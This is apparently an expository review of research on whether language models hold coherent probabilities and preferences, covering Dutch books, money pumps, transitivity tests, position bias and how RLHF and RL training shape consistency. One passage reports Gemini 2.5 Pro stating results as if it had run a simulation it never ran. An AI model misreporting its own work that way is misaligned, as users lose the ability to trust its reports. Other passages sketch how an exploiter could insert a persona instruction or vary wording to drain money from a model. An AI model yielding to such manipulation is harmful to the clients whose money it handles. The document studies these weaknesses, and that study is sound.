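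*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of correction on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. On questions based on news articles, the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation failed a consistency check 43% of the time. After four rounds of correction based on the negation, this fell to 9%. The correction didn't target differences between two wordings of the same question, but the failure rate for those rose from 27% to 36% after one round, then fell to 17% after four. Reducing one kind of contradiction can therefore temporarily make another more common.

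Andrews and Sarkar's measure has the practical advantage of working before the outcome is known. They asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns two, five and ten years ahead and found guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008. They also suggest using the measure as a reward in training.

### Learning within a conversation

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update their probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. In one test, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, they checked whether a model's conclusions agreed with its own judgements about how likely each animal was to produce each answer. In the other, ProteinWorld, the model had to identify an invented protein from laboratory measurements. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the chances of each measurement, so they could compare the model's answer with the correct one.

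Five models that had to answer immediately did badly at both. In an example with four proteins that were equally likely at the start, one measurement should have raised the probability of the first to 96.7% and lowered that of another to 3.3%, with almost nothing left for the other two. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%, which favored the right protein but gave it far too little probability. These errors led the models to choose less useful questions and experiments. By the end, their average probability for the true answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal updater that chose its own experiments.

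The models did much better when allowed to reason before answering. In the protein example, Gemma worked through the formula and got exactly the right probabilities. In Twenty Questions, it remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This suggests that many of the earlier errors came from not doing the calculation rather than from a settled disposition to update differently.

A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula, so the model needed to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run one. In one example, it reported results as if it had run a simulation, giving 85% to a protein whose correct probability was about 26%. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and gave two proteins a probability of zero when the correct values were 16% and 26%. Conditioning can never raise a probability from zero, so no later measurement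 could correct this. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a suitable simulation, and all four of its probabilities were within two percentage points of the correct ones.

The probabilities that Gemini invented added up to 1, so a bookmaker couldn't have made a Dutch book using those probabilities alone. The mistake was in how Gemini got from the starting probabilities to the final ones. A bookmaker who can predict this kind of mistake can exploit it with Lewis's bets.

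## Tests of language models' preferences

Whether a model would accept a losing set of bets or trades depends on what it is disposed to choose. Researchers have tested these dispositions with thousands of small choices about money, investments and moral wrongs, and their results seem to conflict. In one 2026 study, the models' choices between portfolios rarely formed cycles. In another, 24 of 60 sets of moral choices fitted no ranking. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers asked the questions and scored the answers.

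### When an answer reveals a preference

A preference is between options, so it shouldn't depend on their wording or order. If a model chooses $105 tomorrow over $100 today, it should make the same choice when the options are listed in reverse order, and when "tomorrow" is replaced with "in one day". If its answer changes, we have learned how it responds to particular prompts, but not which payment it prefers.

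Models often fail this test. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and in a separate conversation whether the death toll would reach four figures. It gave probabilities of 3% and 10%. If it bet at those odds, it would pay more than three times as much for a bet on the same event under the second description. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) counts such differences as violations of rationality in their own right, because every standard theory assumes that an agent has preferences over the things described, not the descriptions.

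Repetition matters because a model's answers are partly random. Suppose a model favours A over B, B over C, and A over C, but each only 60% of the time. If we ask about each pair once, we will see a cycle 24% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by repeating each question or by reading the probabilities directly from the model. They must then decide how lopsided the probabilities must be to count as a preference.

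Researchers also have to specify what counts as the agent. It could be the model's parameters, which every conversation shares, a persona set up by a prompt, or a single conversation. Andrews recommends assigning the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for consistency only within that role, since the model's preferences in different roles need not agree.

Playing a role can greatly change a model's choices. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, a series of choices between a sure sum and a gamble. It usually took whichever was worth more on average when it reasoned before answering, but it almost never gambled when the researchers told it to pretend to be afraid.

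A company that uses both personas can lose money even if each is consistent, just as it could when it switched between two versions of its trading model. Suppose the model holds $105 of the company's money and trades it to an exploiter for a ticket with a 55% chance of $200, which is worth $110 on average. The exploiter then inserts an instruction to act afraid into the prompt and offers $96 for the ticket. In the experiment, the model instructed to act afraid turned down gambles worth as much as 15% more than the sure amount, so it would probably sell, leaving the company $9 poorer.

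### How the order of options misleads

Many models favour an option because of where it is listed. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models two identical portfolios labelled A and B. A model with no bias would pick each label half the time. Nine of the twelve assigned one label an average probability above 95%.

Choosing by position does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but elsewhere it can create a false cycle. Suppose a model always picks the first option. Asked "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", it picks A, B and C in turn, which looks like a cycle. If the last question is "A or C?" instead, its choices give the ranking A, B, C. Swapping the order of the options in all three of these questions reverses that ranking.

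The habit of favoring the first option can also look like a preferential gap. A model scores each label before answering, and a lead of d points makes one label e^d times as likely as the other. Suppose coming first adds 2 points to an option's score, and the model scores A 0.3 points higher than B on its merits. When A comes first, it leads by 2.3 points and the model picks it 91% of the time. When B comes first, B leads by 1.7 points and the model picks A 15% of the time. Someone who recorded only the likelier answer would find that the model chose the first option in both orders.

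Now suppose we sour A slightly, so that its advantage falls to 0.2 points. The first option still wins in both orders, so the model seems to have no preference between A and B before or after the souring, which is how we would normally recognise a gap. But Buchanan and Foster recover a small preference for A from the scores. They subtract B's lead when B comes first from A's lead when A comes first, then halve the result. Before the souring, this gives (2.3 − 1.7) / 2 = 0.3.

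Corrected scores could also reveal a real preferential gap between options A and B, but only if researchers test worse versions of the options. The sign of a gap would be that the model strongly prefers the original A to a worse version, yet the difference between its scores for A and B barely changes when the worse version replaces the original.

### Measuring inconsistency

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of triples of options on which a model's choices are transitive. A high share can be weak evidence of consistency, because a model that tossed a coin for each pair would score 75%, since only two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Buchanan and Foster use a stricter version that scores only triples in which the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and checks whether the model also picks A over C. A coin-tossing model would score 50% on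 this version.

Counting triples ignores how much a cycle could cost. When an agent spends a budget, economists can measure the cost with two indices. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example with two goods, which could be coffee and tea:

| | Price of a coffee | Price of a tea | Agent buys | Agent spends | Cost of the other day's basket |
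|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 coffee, 2 teas | $5 | $4 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 coffees, 1 tea | $5 | $4 |

On each day, the agent could have bought the other day's basket and kept a dollar. It therefore seems to have preferred Monday's basket on Monday and Tuesday's basket on Tuesday. Unless its tastes changed overnight, its preferences form a cycle.

An exploiter who starts with Monday's basket in stock can sell it to the agent for $5 on Monday and buy Tuesday's basket for $4. On Tuesday the exploiter sells that basket to the agent for $5 and buys Monday's basket back for $4. The exploiter ends with the same stock and $2 more. The *money pump index* is the money that an exploiter can extract from a cycle, divided by the amount the agent spent in that cycle. Here it is 2/10, or 0.20.

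*Afriat's efficiency index* measures how much we must shrink the agent's budgets to remove the cycle. If we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than $4, neither of the agent's choices shows that it prefers one basket to the other. Since $4 is 80% of what the agent spent, the index is 0.80. An index of 1 means the choices contain no cycle, so some utility function fits all of them.

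A long record of purchases can contain many cycles, and economists usually average the money pump index over them. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, points out that 25 purchases allow more than a trillion possible cycles of ten purchases, and proposes estimating the average from a random sample.

An exploiter can sometimes profit by reshuffling purchases even when the buyer's choices reveal no cycle. Suppose someone spends a $1 allowance on one coffee, and later spends a $4 allowance on two coffees at $2 each. An exploiter who bought two coffees on the first day and one on the second would pay $4 for what cost the buyer $5. But the buyer couldn't have afforded two coffees on the first day, so their choices don't suggest that they preferred one coffee to two. Lanier and colleagues count this profit in their measure, which is therefore stricter than a test for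 cycles.

The first well-known use of these methods on a language model was a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 by Chen and colleagues. The model divided budgets between two goods in problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others. According to Andrews, its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But the study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which left few opportunities for cycles. The model is also now several generations old.

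### Do models have rankings?

Buchanan and Foster's portfolios had expected returns of 2% to 18% a year and risk, measured by standard deviation, of 10 to 55 percentage points. The researchers made each model answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. They presented every pair of portfolios in both orders and corrected for position.

Eleven of the twelve models scored between 0.957 and 1.000 on transitivity. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, so about one in seven of its chains ended in a cycle. The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its results table includes the 0.857. All twelve models preferred any portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.

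*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) also reports that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models generally satisfied transitivity, and that the exceptions were all versions tuned for chat or for following instructions. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues argue that models' values become more coherent as models get larger. Andrews summarises their results as showing that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, although some of the goals their choices imply are unappealing.

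The results for moral choices were messier. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models every pair from a set of seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked which was worse. They repeated these 21 comparisons at six levels of severity, with each pair shown in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

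In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking, meaning that the model gave the higher-ranked wrong at least half of the probability in every pair. The model gave it at least 90% in every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.

The researchers also considered whether a model might have several rankings and use a different one each time, as we might expect from a system that learned from millions of authors. Such a mixture would still have to obey certain rules. For example, if the model always picks A over B and B over C, every ranking in the mixture puts A above C, so the model must always pick A over C. Only 13 of the 60 sets obeyed all such rules, so a mixture of rankings mostly doesn't explain the models' choices on these questions.

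Reversing the order of the wrongs changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

### Why the results differ

The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks, because their scores count different things. Buchanan and Foster's score is a share of triples, whereas a set of seven wrongs contains 35 triples and fails if even one is a cycle. If each triple independently had a 98% chance of being transitive, the whole set would pass only about 49% of the time. A model that chose at random in each of the 21 pairs would produce a ranking in only about one set in 416, so 36 out of 60 is evidence of a lot of structure.

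However, some of that structure may come from the options' position, since a model that always favours the first option can produce a ranking. Wasson and colleagues tested each order of the options separately, while Buchanan and Foster combined the two orders before looking for cycles.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a complete ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. These average rankings were almost the same for all four models, but they didn't match the models' rankings in individual sets. The researchers warn that any study that pools answers before testing them may find a ranking that the model never uses.

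Averaging over the order of two options removes a distortion, because the order has nothing to do with their merits, but averaging over levels of severity may be a mistake. A mild betrayal and a serious one are different acts, and a sensible person might rank them differently. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both order and severity at once, so their result doesn't show how orderly the models' preferences would have looked after a correction for order alone.

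The uncorrected answers may matter more for exploitation, because an exploiter chooses the order and wording of each offer and needs only one that works. A model whose corrected ranking is perfectly consistent could still swap A for B when B comes first, then swap B back for A when A comes first.

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word will have intransitive preferences when prompted to choose between actions, which makes it open to a money pump. The perfect scores of several models in Buchanan and Foster's study don't refute this, since those models might have cyclic preferences over options that nobody tested. But the scores suggest that cycles can be rare when a few numbers describe everything that matters about the options.

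### The other axioms

Tak and colleagues tested several small models on all four axioms of expected utility theory. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more consistently than models that answered immediately, but some of the tests are weak evidence of whether a model satisfies the axioms.

To test Completeness, Tak and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted a violation if the model changed its answer or declined to compare the options. A model that always picks the first option would fail, even though it might have no preferential gaps. Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" to mean the probability that a model answers with one of the letters offered. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because about a quarter of its probability went to other words or symbols. Neither test involves making an option slightly worse, so they can't be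 used to distinguish a preferential gap from indifference.

To test Continuity, Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. They raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and a model passed if it switched from the sure sum to the gamble only once. Buchanan and Foster ran a similar test with portfolios and found no violations. But Continuity is in doubt mainly when one outcome seems infinitely worse than the others, as an injury was for the delivery robot, and these tests included nothing worse than a poor investment.

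The test of Independence has a similar limitation. In Tak and colleagues' example, one option has a 67% chance of paying $30, the other has the same chance of paying $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. The prompt also tells the model to maximise its monetary gain. The first option is at least as good whatever happens, so even the risk-weighted agent that made both of the Allais choices would pass. A better test would use the Allais choices and leave the goal open. With the current test, part of the benefit of reasoning may be that the models got better at comparing numbers and following instructions.

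Buchanan and Foster also tested *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which is a different condition from the Independence axiom despite the similar name. They added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the original two. This shouldn't affect how often a model picks one of the original two relative to the other. Apart from bias between identical portfolios, this was the weakest result for most of the models whose scores they could read in full. Scores across all twelve models ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4, which corresponds to a change in the relative odds by a factor of about 15, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, a factor of about 1.2.

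However, this index favours indecisive models. Gemma 4's scores responded almost forty times as strongly to a portfolio's quality as Llama 3.1 8B's did, so an irrelevant extra portfolio could also move them much further. Of the seven open-weight models, the three that responded least to quality got the three best results. Buchanan and Foster add that the extra portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model favoured an option rather than which one it favoured, so it would usually affect the outcome only when two options were nearly tied.

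### Risk, ambiguity and delay

All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were averse to risk. The researchers summarised each model's attitude with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, both in percentage points, and a higher β means more caution. The estimates of β ran from about 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. Suppose a client can choose between a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30 points, and one with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 15. The formula predicts that Qwen would choose the first and Ministral the second, so a client who gave no instructions about risk would get a different portfolio from each.

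V is the expected utility of a return x whose utility is x − βx². A model that followed the formula exactly would therefore maximise expected utility, and the usual money pumps wouldn't work on it. The formula accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' scores. But portfolios described only by their average and spread can't show whether a model would also make the Allais choices.

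Tak and colleagues found almost no risk aversion in Qwen3-4B when it reasoned first. The model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning and an average payoff within 15% of that sum. It switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff equaled the sure sum. Often, models that didn't reason first hardly responded to the difference in value.

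Much of the disagreement may arise because the models Buchanan and Foster tested answered without reasoning. The form of the question probably matters too. A gamble in dollars prompts a model to calculate the average payoff, while a question about an annual portfolio may lead it to draw on investment advice, which usually recommends some caution. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, so researchers could separate these explanations by giving it both kinds of question, with and without reasoning.

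To test loss aversion, Tak and colleagues offered models 50-50 gambles to win one sum or lose another, each between $5 and $14. People typically want the possible gain to be clearly larger than the possible loss. When the Qwen3 models reasoned, they needed the gain to be only slightly larger than the loss. Some models that didn't reason became more willing to gamble as the possible loss grew, which the researchers take as a sign that these models didn't understand the task.

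Most models strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. When betting on drawing a red ball, they nearly always chose an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls over an urn of 50 balls in unknown proportions. One model, an Olmo version without reasoning, mostly chose according to the order of the options, which made it seem to have no preference.

Consistently choosing the urn with known odds is weaker evidence of irrationality than it seems. An agent that thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn is indifferent between the bets, and can break the tie by always choosing the known odds. An agent that suspects the unknown urn contains fewer red balls has a good reason to avoid it. To show a conflict like Ellsberg's, researchers would also have to offer the same bet on black, and add a dollar to the prize for the unknown urn to rule out ties.

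Tak and colleagues had models choose between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later. Qwen3-4B needed less extra money to accept a longer wait than a shorter one, the opposite of normal discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B needed more, as expected, though it discounted short delays only weakly. The analysis relates each choice to the length of the wait and the size of the extra payment, but not to how far off the earlier payment is. It therefore can't show whether a model's preferences reverse as that payment gets closer, as a hyperbolic discounter's do.

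### Do stated beliefs explain choices?

The beliefs and reasons a model gives may not explain its choices, even if those choices are orderly. In one of Tak and colleagues' transcripts, a Qwen3 model had to say whether it preferred $20 or $30. In its written reasoning, the model went back and forth before deciding to answer that it was indifferent, because it couldn't receive money, but it then chose the $30.

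Yamin and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Do LLMs act like rational agents?* (2026). They asked models for probabilities as part of a decision, then checked whether those probabilities fully explained the models' choices. For example, suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of having a disease, and treatment has the same benefits and drawbacks for both. If the model recommends treating only one, something other than its stated probability must be affecting the decision. Andrews reports that the study found inconsistencies of this kind, which suggests that models' stated probabilities are not a fully coherent basis for their decisions.

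The guaranteed profits that Andrews and Sarkar calculated from stated probabilities therefore may not predict what a model would lose. A fuller test would check whether one set of probabilities and one utility function explain all of a model's investments across several possible events. Andrews wrote in February 2026 that nobody appeared to have run such a test directly.

### From answers to trades

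An exploiter can use a cycle in a model's answers to choose which trades to offer. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed in a 2025 paper that money pumps built this way can exploit language models' intransitive preferences, and they proposed correcting the models' outputs to prevent it. But a model that gives cyclic answers to separate questions might still refuse the trades when they come one after another and it can see what it has already paid. The experiments by Tak and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster, and Wasson and colleagues can't show whether models would refuse, because they recorded separate answers and didn't have the models trade.

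A result from Tak and colleagues suggests a money pump that needs only one object. People usually ask for more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it. Qwen3-4B did the reverse, and other models that reasoned showed similar trends. A person who would sell a mug for no less than $10 and buy one for no more than $5 may miss some good deals, but nobody can pump them by trading the mug back and forth. A model with those prices reversed would buy the mug for $10, sell it back for $5, and lose $5 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to quote fair prices instead of bargaining for themselves. If so, a model might quote different prices when spending a client's money.

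The Upfront Money Pump would make a good test of cyclic preferences, because the model would know every offer in advance. Researchers would first need three options on which the model's choices form a cycle in every order and wording. They would also need a small payment that the model cares about. They could then list the three offers and let the model respond to them in one conversation. Different agents with the same cycle would behave differently:

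| What the model does | What would explain it |
|---|---|
| Pays at the first offer and keeps A | It looks ahead and follows its preferences |
| Refuses to pay, then takes B | It regulates itself, as Ahmed suggests |
| Refuses the first two offers, then takes C | It treats each offer as if it were the only one |
| Refuses all three offers and keeps A for free | It sticks to a plan |

Only the first of these models loses money. The third would avoid this pump but lose money to the standard one, so researchers would need to try both.

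These tests would also need a comparison in which the model's preferences among the three options form no cycle. A model that pays in that case too may just tend to accept offers. A refusal would also be hard to interpret, because language models are trained on a good deal of text about money pumps and might recognise the puzzle. Presenting A, B and C as three cloud-computing plans, with the payment as an ordinary renewal fee, would make recognition less likely.

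## How training creates and removes inconsistency

A test that finds a cycle in a model's choices doesn't show what caused it. One possible cause is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text written by people who disagree with one another.

### Predicting authors who disagree

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that even a perfect predictor can produce contradictory probabilities. Suppose two authors have written equal amounts about a disputed claim. One always asserts it and writes formally 60% of the time, while the other always denies it and writes formally 40% of the time. A formal passage about the claim therefore has a 60% chance of coming from the author who asserts it.

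An ideal predictor learns this correlation between style and author. It gives "true" a probability of 0.6 when asked about the claim formally and 0.4 when asked informally. A bookmaker can sell the predictor a $1 ticket on the claim for 60 cents by asking formally, then buy it back for 40 cents by asking informally. He makes 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. (Andrews and Sarkar's measure would give 0.1, because it divides the profit by the total stake and he trades two tickets.) In general, if the correlation is ρ, the two probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and the profit on one ticket is ρ.

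Both authors are consistent. The model is also consistent within one style, since it gives the claim a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.4 whenever the question is formal. More training text or a larger network would only bring its answers closer to 0.6 and 0.4. The training algorithm scores each prediction separately and never compares the model's answers to the same question in two styles.

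Dragonevskiy accepts that the model is right to take style into account when predicting training text, where style is evidence about who is writing. But he argues that a user's style is not evidence about the claim itself, which is no more likely to be true when the user asks about it in English instead of Russian, or formally instead of informally. The model can't learn this from predicting text, because nothing in that task indicates which differences in wording a future user will consider irrelevant. He therefore describes the problem as a mismatch between what training rewards and what users need, not as an error in the model's reasoning.

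This reply seems right, but it limits what the theorem proves. As predictions of text, 0.6 and 0.4 don't conflict, because "a formal writer will assert this" and "an informal writer will assert this" are different events. They conflict only when someone treats both as the probability of the claim itself. Whether they conflict also depends on a judgement about which wordings are equivalent. For example, a question full of medical vocabulary may come from a doctor who means something more precise than a patient would.

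The same mechanism could affect preferences. If the formal author prefers A to B and the informal author prefers B to A, a model that always gives the likelier answer will choose A when the offer is formal and B when it is informal. An exploiter could alternate between formal and informal offers and charge the model for each trade.

Dragonevskiy looked for contradictions of this kind in SmolLM3 and three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Within a single question format, the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model, which was the condition he had set in advance for dropping the project. He then compared formats. Between yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English, the average profit per unit of total stake was 0.151 for the smallest Qwen model, 0.021 for the middle one and 0.064 for the largest. A profit of 0.064 means the two probabilities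 differed by about 13 percentage points on average.

The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities and about which of two people was older. Most of its contradictions were about mountain heights and river lengths, about which it seemed uncertain. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it, as Dragonevskiy acknowledges, because he found the pattern only after his planned analysis had failed. The models had also been through later stages of training, which could have added or removed contradictions.

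### Annotators whose majority goes in a circle

The next stage uses human comparisons, and these can form a cycle even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a user asks for advice about a job offer, and the model can give a short answer, a cautious answer or a detailed answer. Three annotators rank them:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Short | Cautious | Detailed |
| Ben | Cautious | Detailed | Short |
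| Chloe | Detailed | Short | Cautious |

Ana and Chloe prefer the short answer to the cautious one, Ana and Ben prefer the cautious answer to the detailed one, and Ben and Chloe prefer the detailed answer to the short one. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, known in voting theory since the eighteenth century.

A reward model that gives each answer one score can't reproduce the cycle. Under the usual formula, a two-thirds majority for one answer over another corresponds to a lead of ln 2, or about 0.69 points. The short answer would have to lead the cautious one by 0.69, the cautious one would have to lead the detailed one by 0.69, and the detailed one would have to lead the short one by 0.69. But for any scores r,

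[r(short) − r(cautious)] + [r(cautious) − r(detailed)] + [r(detailed) − r(short)] = 0,

and the three leads add up to 2.08. The best the reward model can do is to give all three answers the same score. It then predicts that annotators will split evenly on every pair, and the cycle disappears.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no ties, answers can be given scores that match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They estimate that with three answers and random proportions of annotators holding each of the six possible rankings, about 6% of cases are cyclic. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1, provided that at least three annotators draw their rankings at random from a fairly broad family of distributions.

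That result is probably less serious for reward models than it sounds. Real annotators may agree much more than random draws would, especially if a question has a correct answer. Among thousands of possible answers, the one cycle that the theorem guarantees might also involve only answers that no developer would want.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more powerful reward model can expose more cycles. If the network can't distinguish the short answer from the detailed one, it has only two kinds of answer to score. Annotators split evenly between these, because the cautious answer loses to the short one by the same margin as it beats the detailed one. A network that can tell all three apart has more information, but no set of scores can fit the comparisons. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference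 datasets, total error was often lowest when the network's representation had an intermediate level of detail. The paper extends the result to methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The scores can also depend on which comparisons the developers collected. If annotators compare short with cautious answers and cautious with detailed ones, but never short with detailed ones, the reward model gives the short answer a lead of 1.39 over the detailed one. It predicts that 80% of annotators would choose the short answer, when only a third would. With different gaps in the data, a different answer would rank first. Developers who collect new comparisons after each round of training might therefore get a new ranking even if the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

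The formula treats any departure from the scores as noise, as if annotators knew which answer was best and sometimes made mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to this model of human choice because people's departures from maximising utility are often systematic. In the job-offer example, Ana, Ben and Chloe make no mistakes, but the reward model's even split makes it look as if they had answered at random.

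### What a consistent reward leaves open

A language model can still learn a cycle after the reward model has erased one. A reward model scores an answer to a particular request, so its scores rule out cycles only among rival answers to the same request. Its scores for different requests needn't be consistent with each other. For example, a language model can earn a high score for answering "A" to "A or B?", "B" to "B or C?" and "C" to "C or A?". If most annotators approve of each of these answers, the reward model can fit all their judgements perfectly, and training will then reward the cycle.

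Even if the reward model's scores are consistent across requests, the language model's choices between options that weren't in its training still depend on how it generalises. The reward model might rank those options well, but it isn't used when the language model chooses.

### Looking for an equilibrium

Some researchers avoid scores altogether. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a network that takes two answers and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first to the second. Such a network can represent a cycle, because its estimate for one pair doesn't restrict its estimates for the others.

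The network can't identify which answer is best overall, so the language model needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues set up a game between two policies. Each produces an answer to the same request, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to its opponent's. The aim is to find a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither policy can raise its payoff by changing its answers while the other stays the same. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

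In the job-offer example, a policy that always gives the short answer loses two-thirds of the time to one that always gives the detailed answer. A policy that gives each of the three answers a third of the time wins half the time against any policy. Against the detailed answer, it wins with probability ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅓ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ½ = ½, where the terms are for its short, cautious and detailed answers. It also wins half the time against each of the other two answers, so this mixture is the equilibrium.

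The two approaches respond differently to small changes in opinion. Suppose that 70% of a larger group of annotators prefer the short answer to the cautious one, and that the other two majorities are still two-thirds. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the short answer now gets the highest score. A model that maximised the score would always give it, although two-thirds of people would rather have the detailed answer. If the 70% fell to 63%, the cautious answer would score highest and the model would always give that instead. The equilibrium policy would only change its mixture, giving the detailed answer 37.5% of the time at 70% and about 28% of the time at 63%. Munos and colleagues use an example like this to argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better. In practice, developers usually penalise both kinds of policy for moving too far from the original model,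 which reduces the difference between them.

Liu and colleagues show that if a majority prefers one answer to every other, the only equilibrium is to give that answer every time, even if the remaining answers form a cycle. If no such answer exists and there are no ties, every equilibrium is a mixture of answers.

Munos and colleagues used the approach to train models to summarise text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports competitive results from using it to tune language models, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

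Equilibrium methods may pass the annotators' cycle on to the agent. Mixing the three answers is harmless when all of them are available, but a cycle can appear if the agent chooses between two at a time and always picks the equilibrium for that pair. With two options, the equilibrium is whichever one the majority prefers. The agent will therefore choose the short answer over the cautious one, the cautious one over the detailed one, and the detailed one over the short one. If the majorities would still prefer these answers after a small charge for switching to them, the agent is open to the Upfront Money Pump. A reward model avoids the cycle by overruling a majority on at least one pair or treating all three answers as equal. Developers may therefore have to choose between respecting every majority and avoiding cycles.

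### When a policy inherits the ordering of its return

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results avoids the problem of disagreeing annotators. Each attempt gets a single number, the return, so ranking attempts by return can't produce a cycle. If the return gave each option the same value whatever the alternatives were, a policy that always chose the action with the highest expected return would make transitive choices. Those choices would also satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory, with the return as the utility.

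Real training can produce cyclic choices even when the return ranks the options consistently. Suppose an agent learns to choose between box A, which holds three coins, box B, which holds two, and box C, which holds one. Its return is the number of coins it collects, and it stores what it learns in a table with a separate entry for each situation. During training it chooses between A and B, and between B and C, but never between A and C. It learns to take A over B and B over C, while its entry for "A or C" keeps an arbitrary starting value. If that value happens to make it take C, its choices form a cycle, even though its return ranks A above B and B above C.

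More experience would fix this, because with a table like the agent's, standard algorithms reach the best policy if they try every action in every situation often enough. But language models and most modern agents face far too many situations for a table, so they use networks that share what they learn across situations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that without a table, there is no general guarantee of reaching the best policy. The algorithms are sensitive to their settings and starting points, and they can settle on a worse policy without any sign of it.

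Sharing can still help with consistency. If the network learns how many coins each box is worth and compares the totals, it will take A over C the first time it is offered the two. If it learns a separate habit for each pair of boxes, it may not. Both networks could earn a perfect return in training, so a developer can't tell from the return alone which one they have. They can find out by offering the agent pairs that training left out.

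The return may also leave many trajectories tied. If a coding agent gets 1 point when its program passes the tests and 0 when it doesn't, every passing program earns the same return, even if one costs the user $10 more in computing fees. The agent's choice between passing programs may come from habits it acquired while predicting text, and those habits could be cyclic. An exploiter who charged a fee at every step of the cycle would take the user's money without lowering the agent's return. Training can teach the agent to avoid such losses only if the reward counts them.

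### Penalties for inconsistency

Developers could also train for consistency directly. Andrews proposes using representation theorems to measure how far a model's answers are from fitting any coherent objective, and adding that distance to the training score as a penalty. The developer would generate artificial problems, collect the model's answers and calculate the penalty. Nobody would have to supply correct answers or decide in advance which objective the model should have. Andrews hasn't tested this in training.

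He suggests three penalties. One is the largest profit that a bookmaker can guarantee from the model's probabilities. Another, based on Afriat's efficiency index, penalises purchases that form a cycle. He prefers this index to the money pump index because a tiny change in a purchase can make the money pump index jump, which is awkward for an algorithm that improves a model in small steps.

The remaining penalty tests probabilities and preferences together, which can catch contradictions that separate tests miss. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry:

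| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 60¢ | 40¢ | 14 | 9 |
| $24 | 40¢ | 60¢ | 18 | 28 |

The purchases don't form a cycle, because the model couldn't have afforded the larger set of tickets with $12. But if the model maximises expected utility and isn't risk-seeking, no coherent forecast can justify both purchases. To buy more rain tickets than dry ones when rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry ones cost 40, it should assign rain a probability of at least 60%, and to make the other purchase, it should assign dry weather a probability of at least 60%. Andrews would measure the contradiction by how much we would have to shrink the larger holdings to remove it, which is about 36% here.

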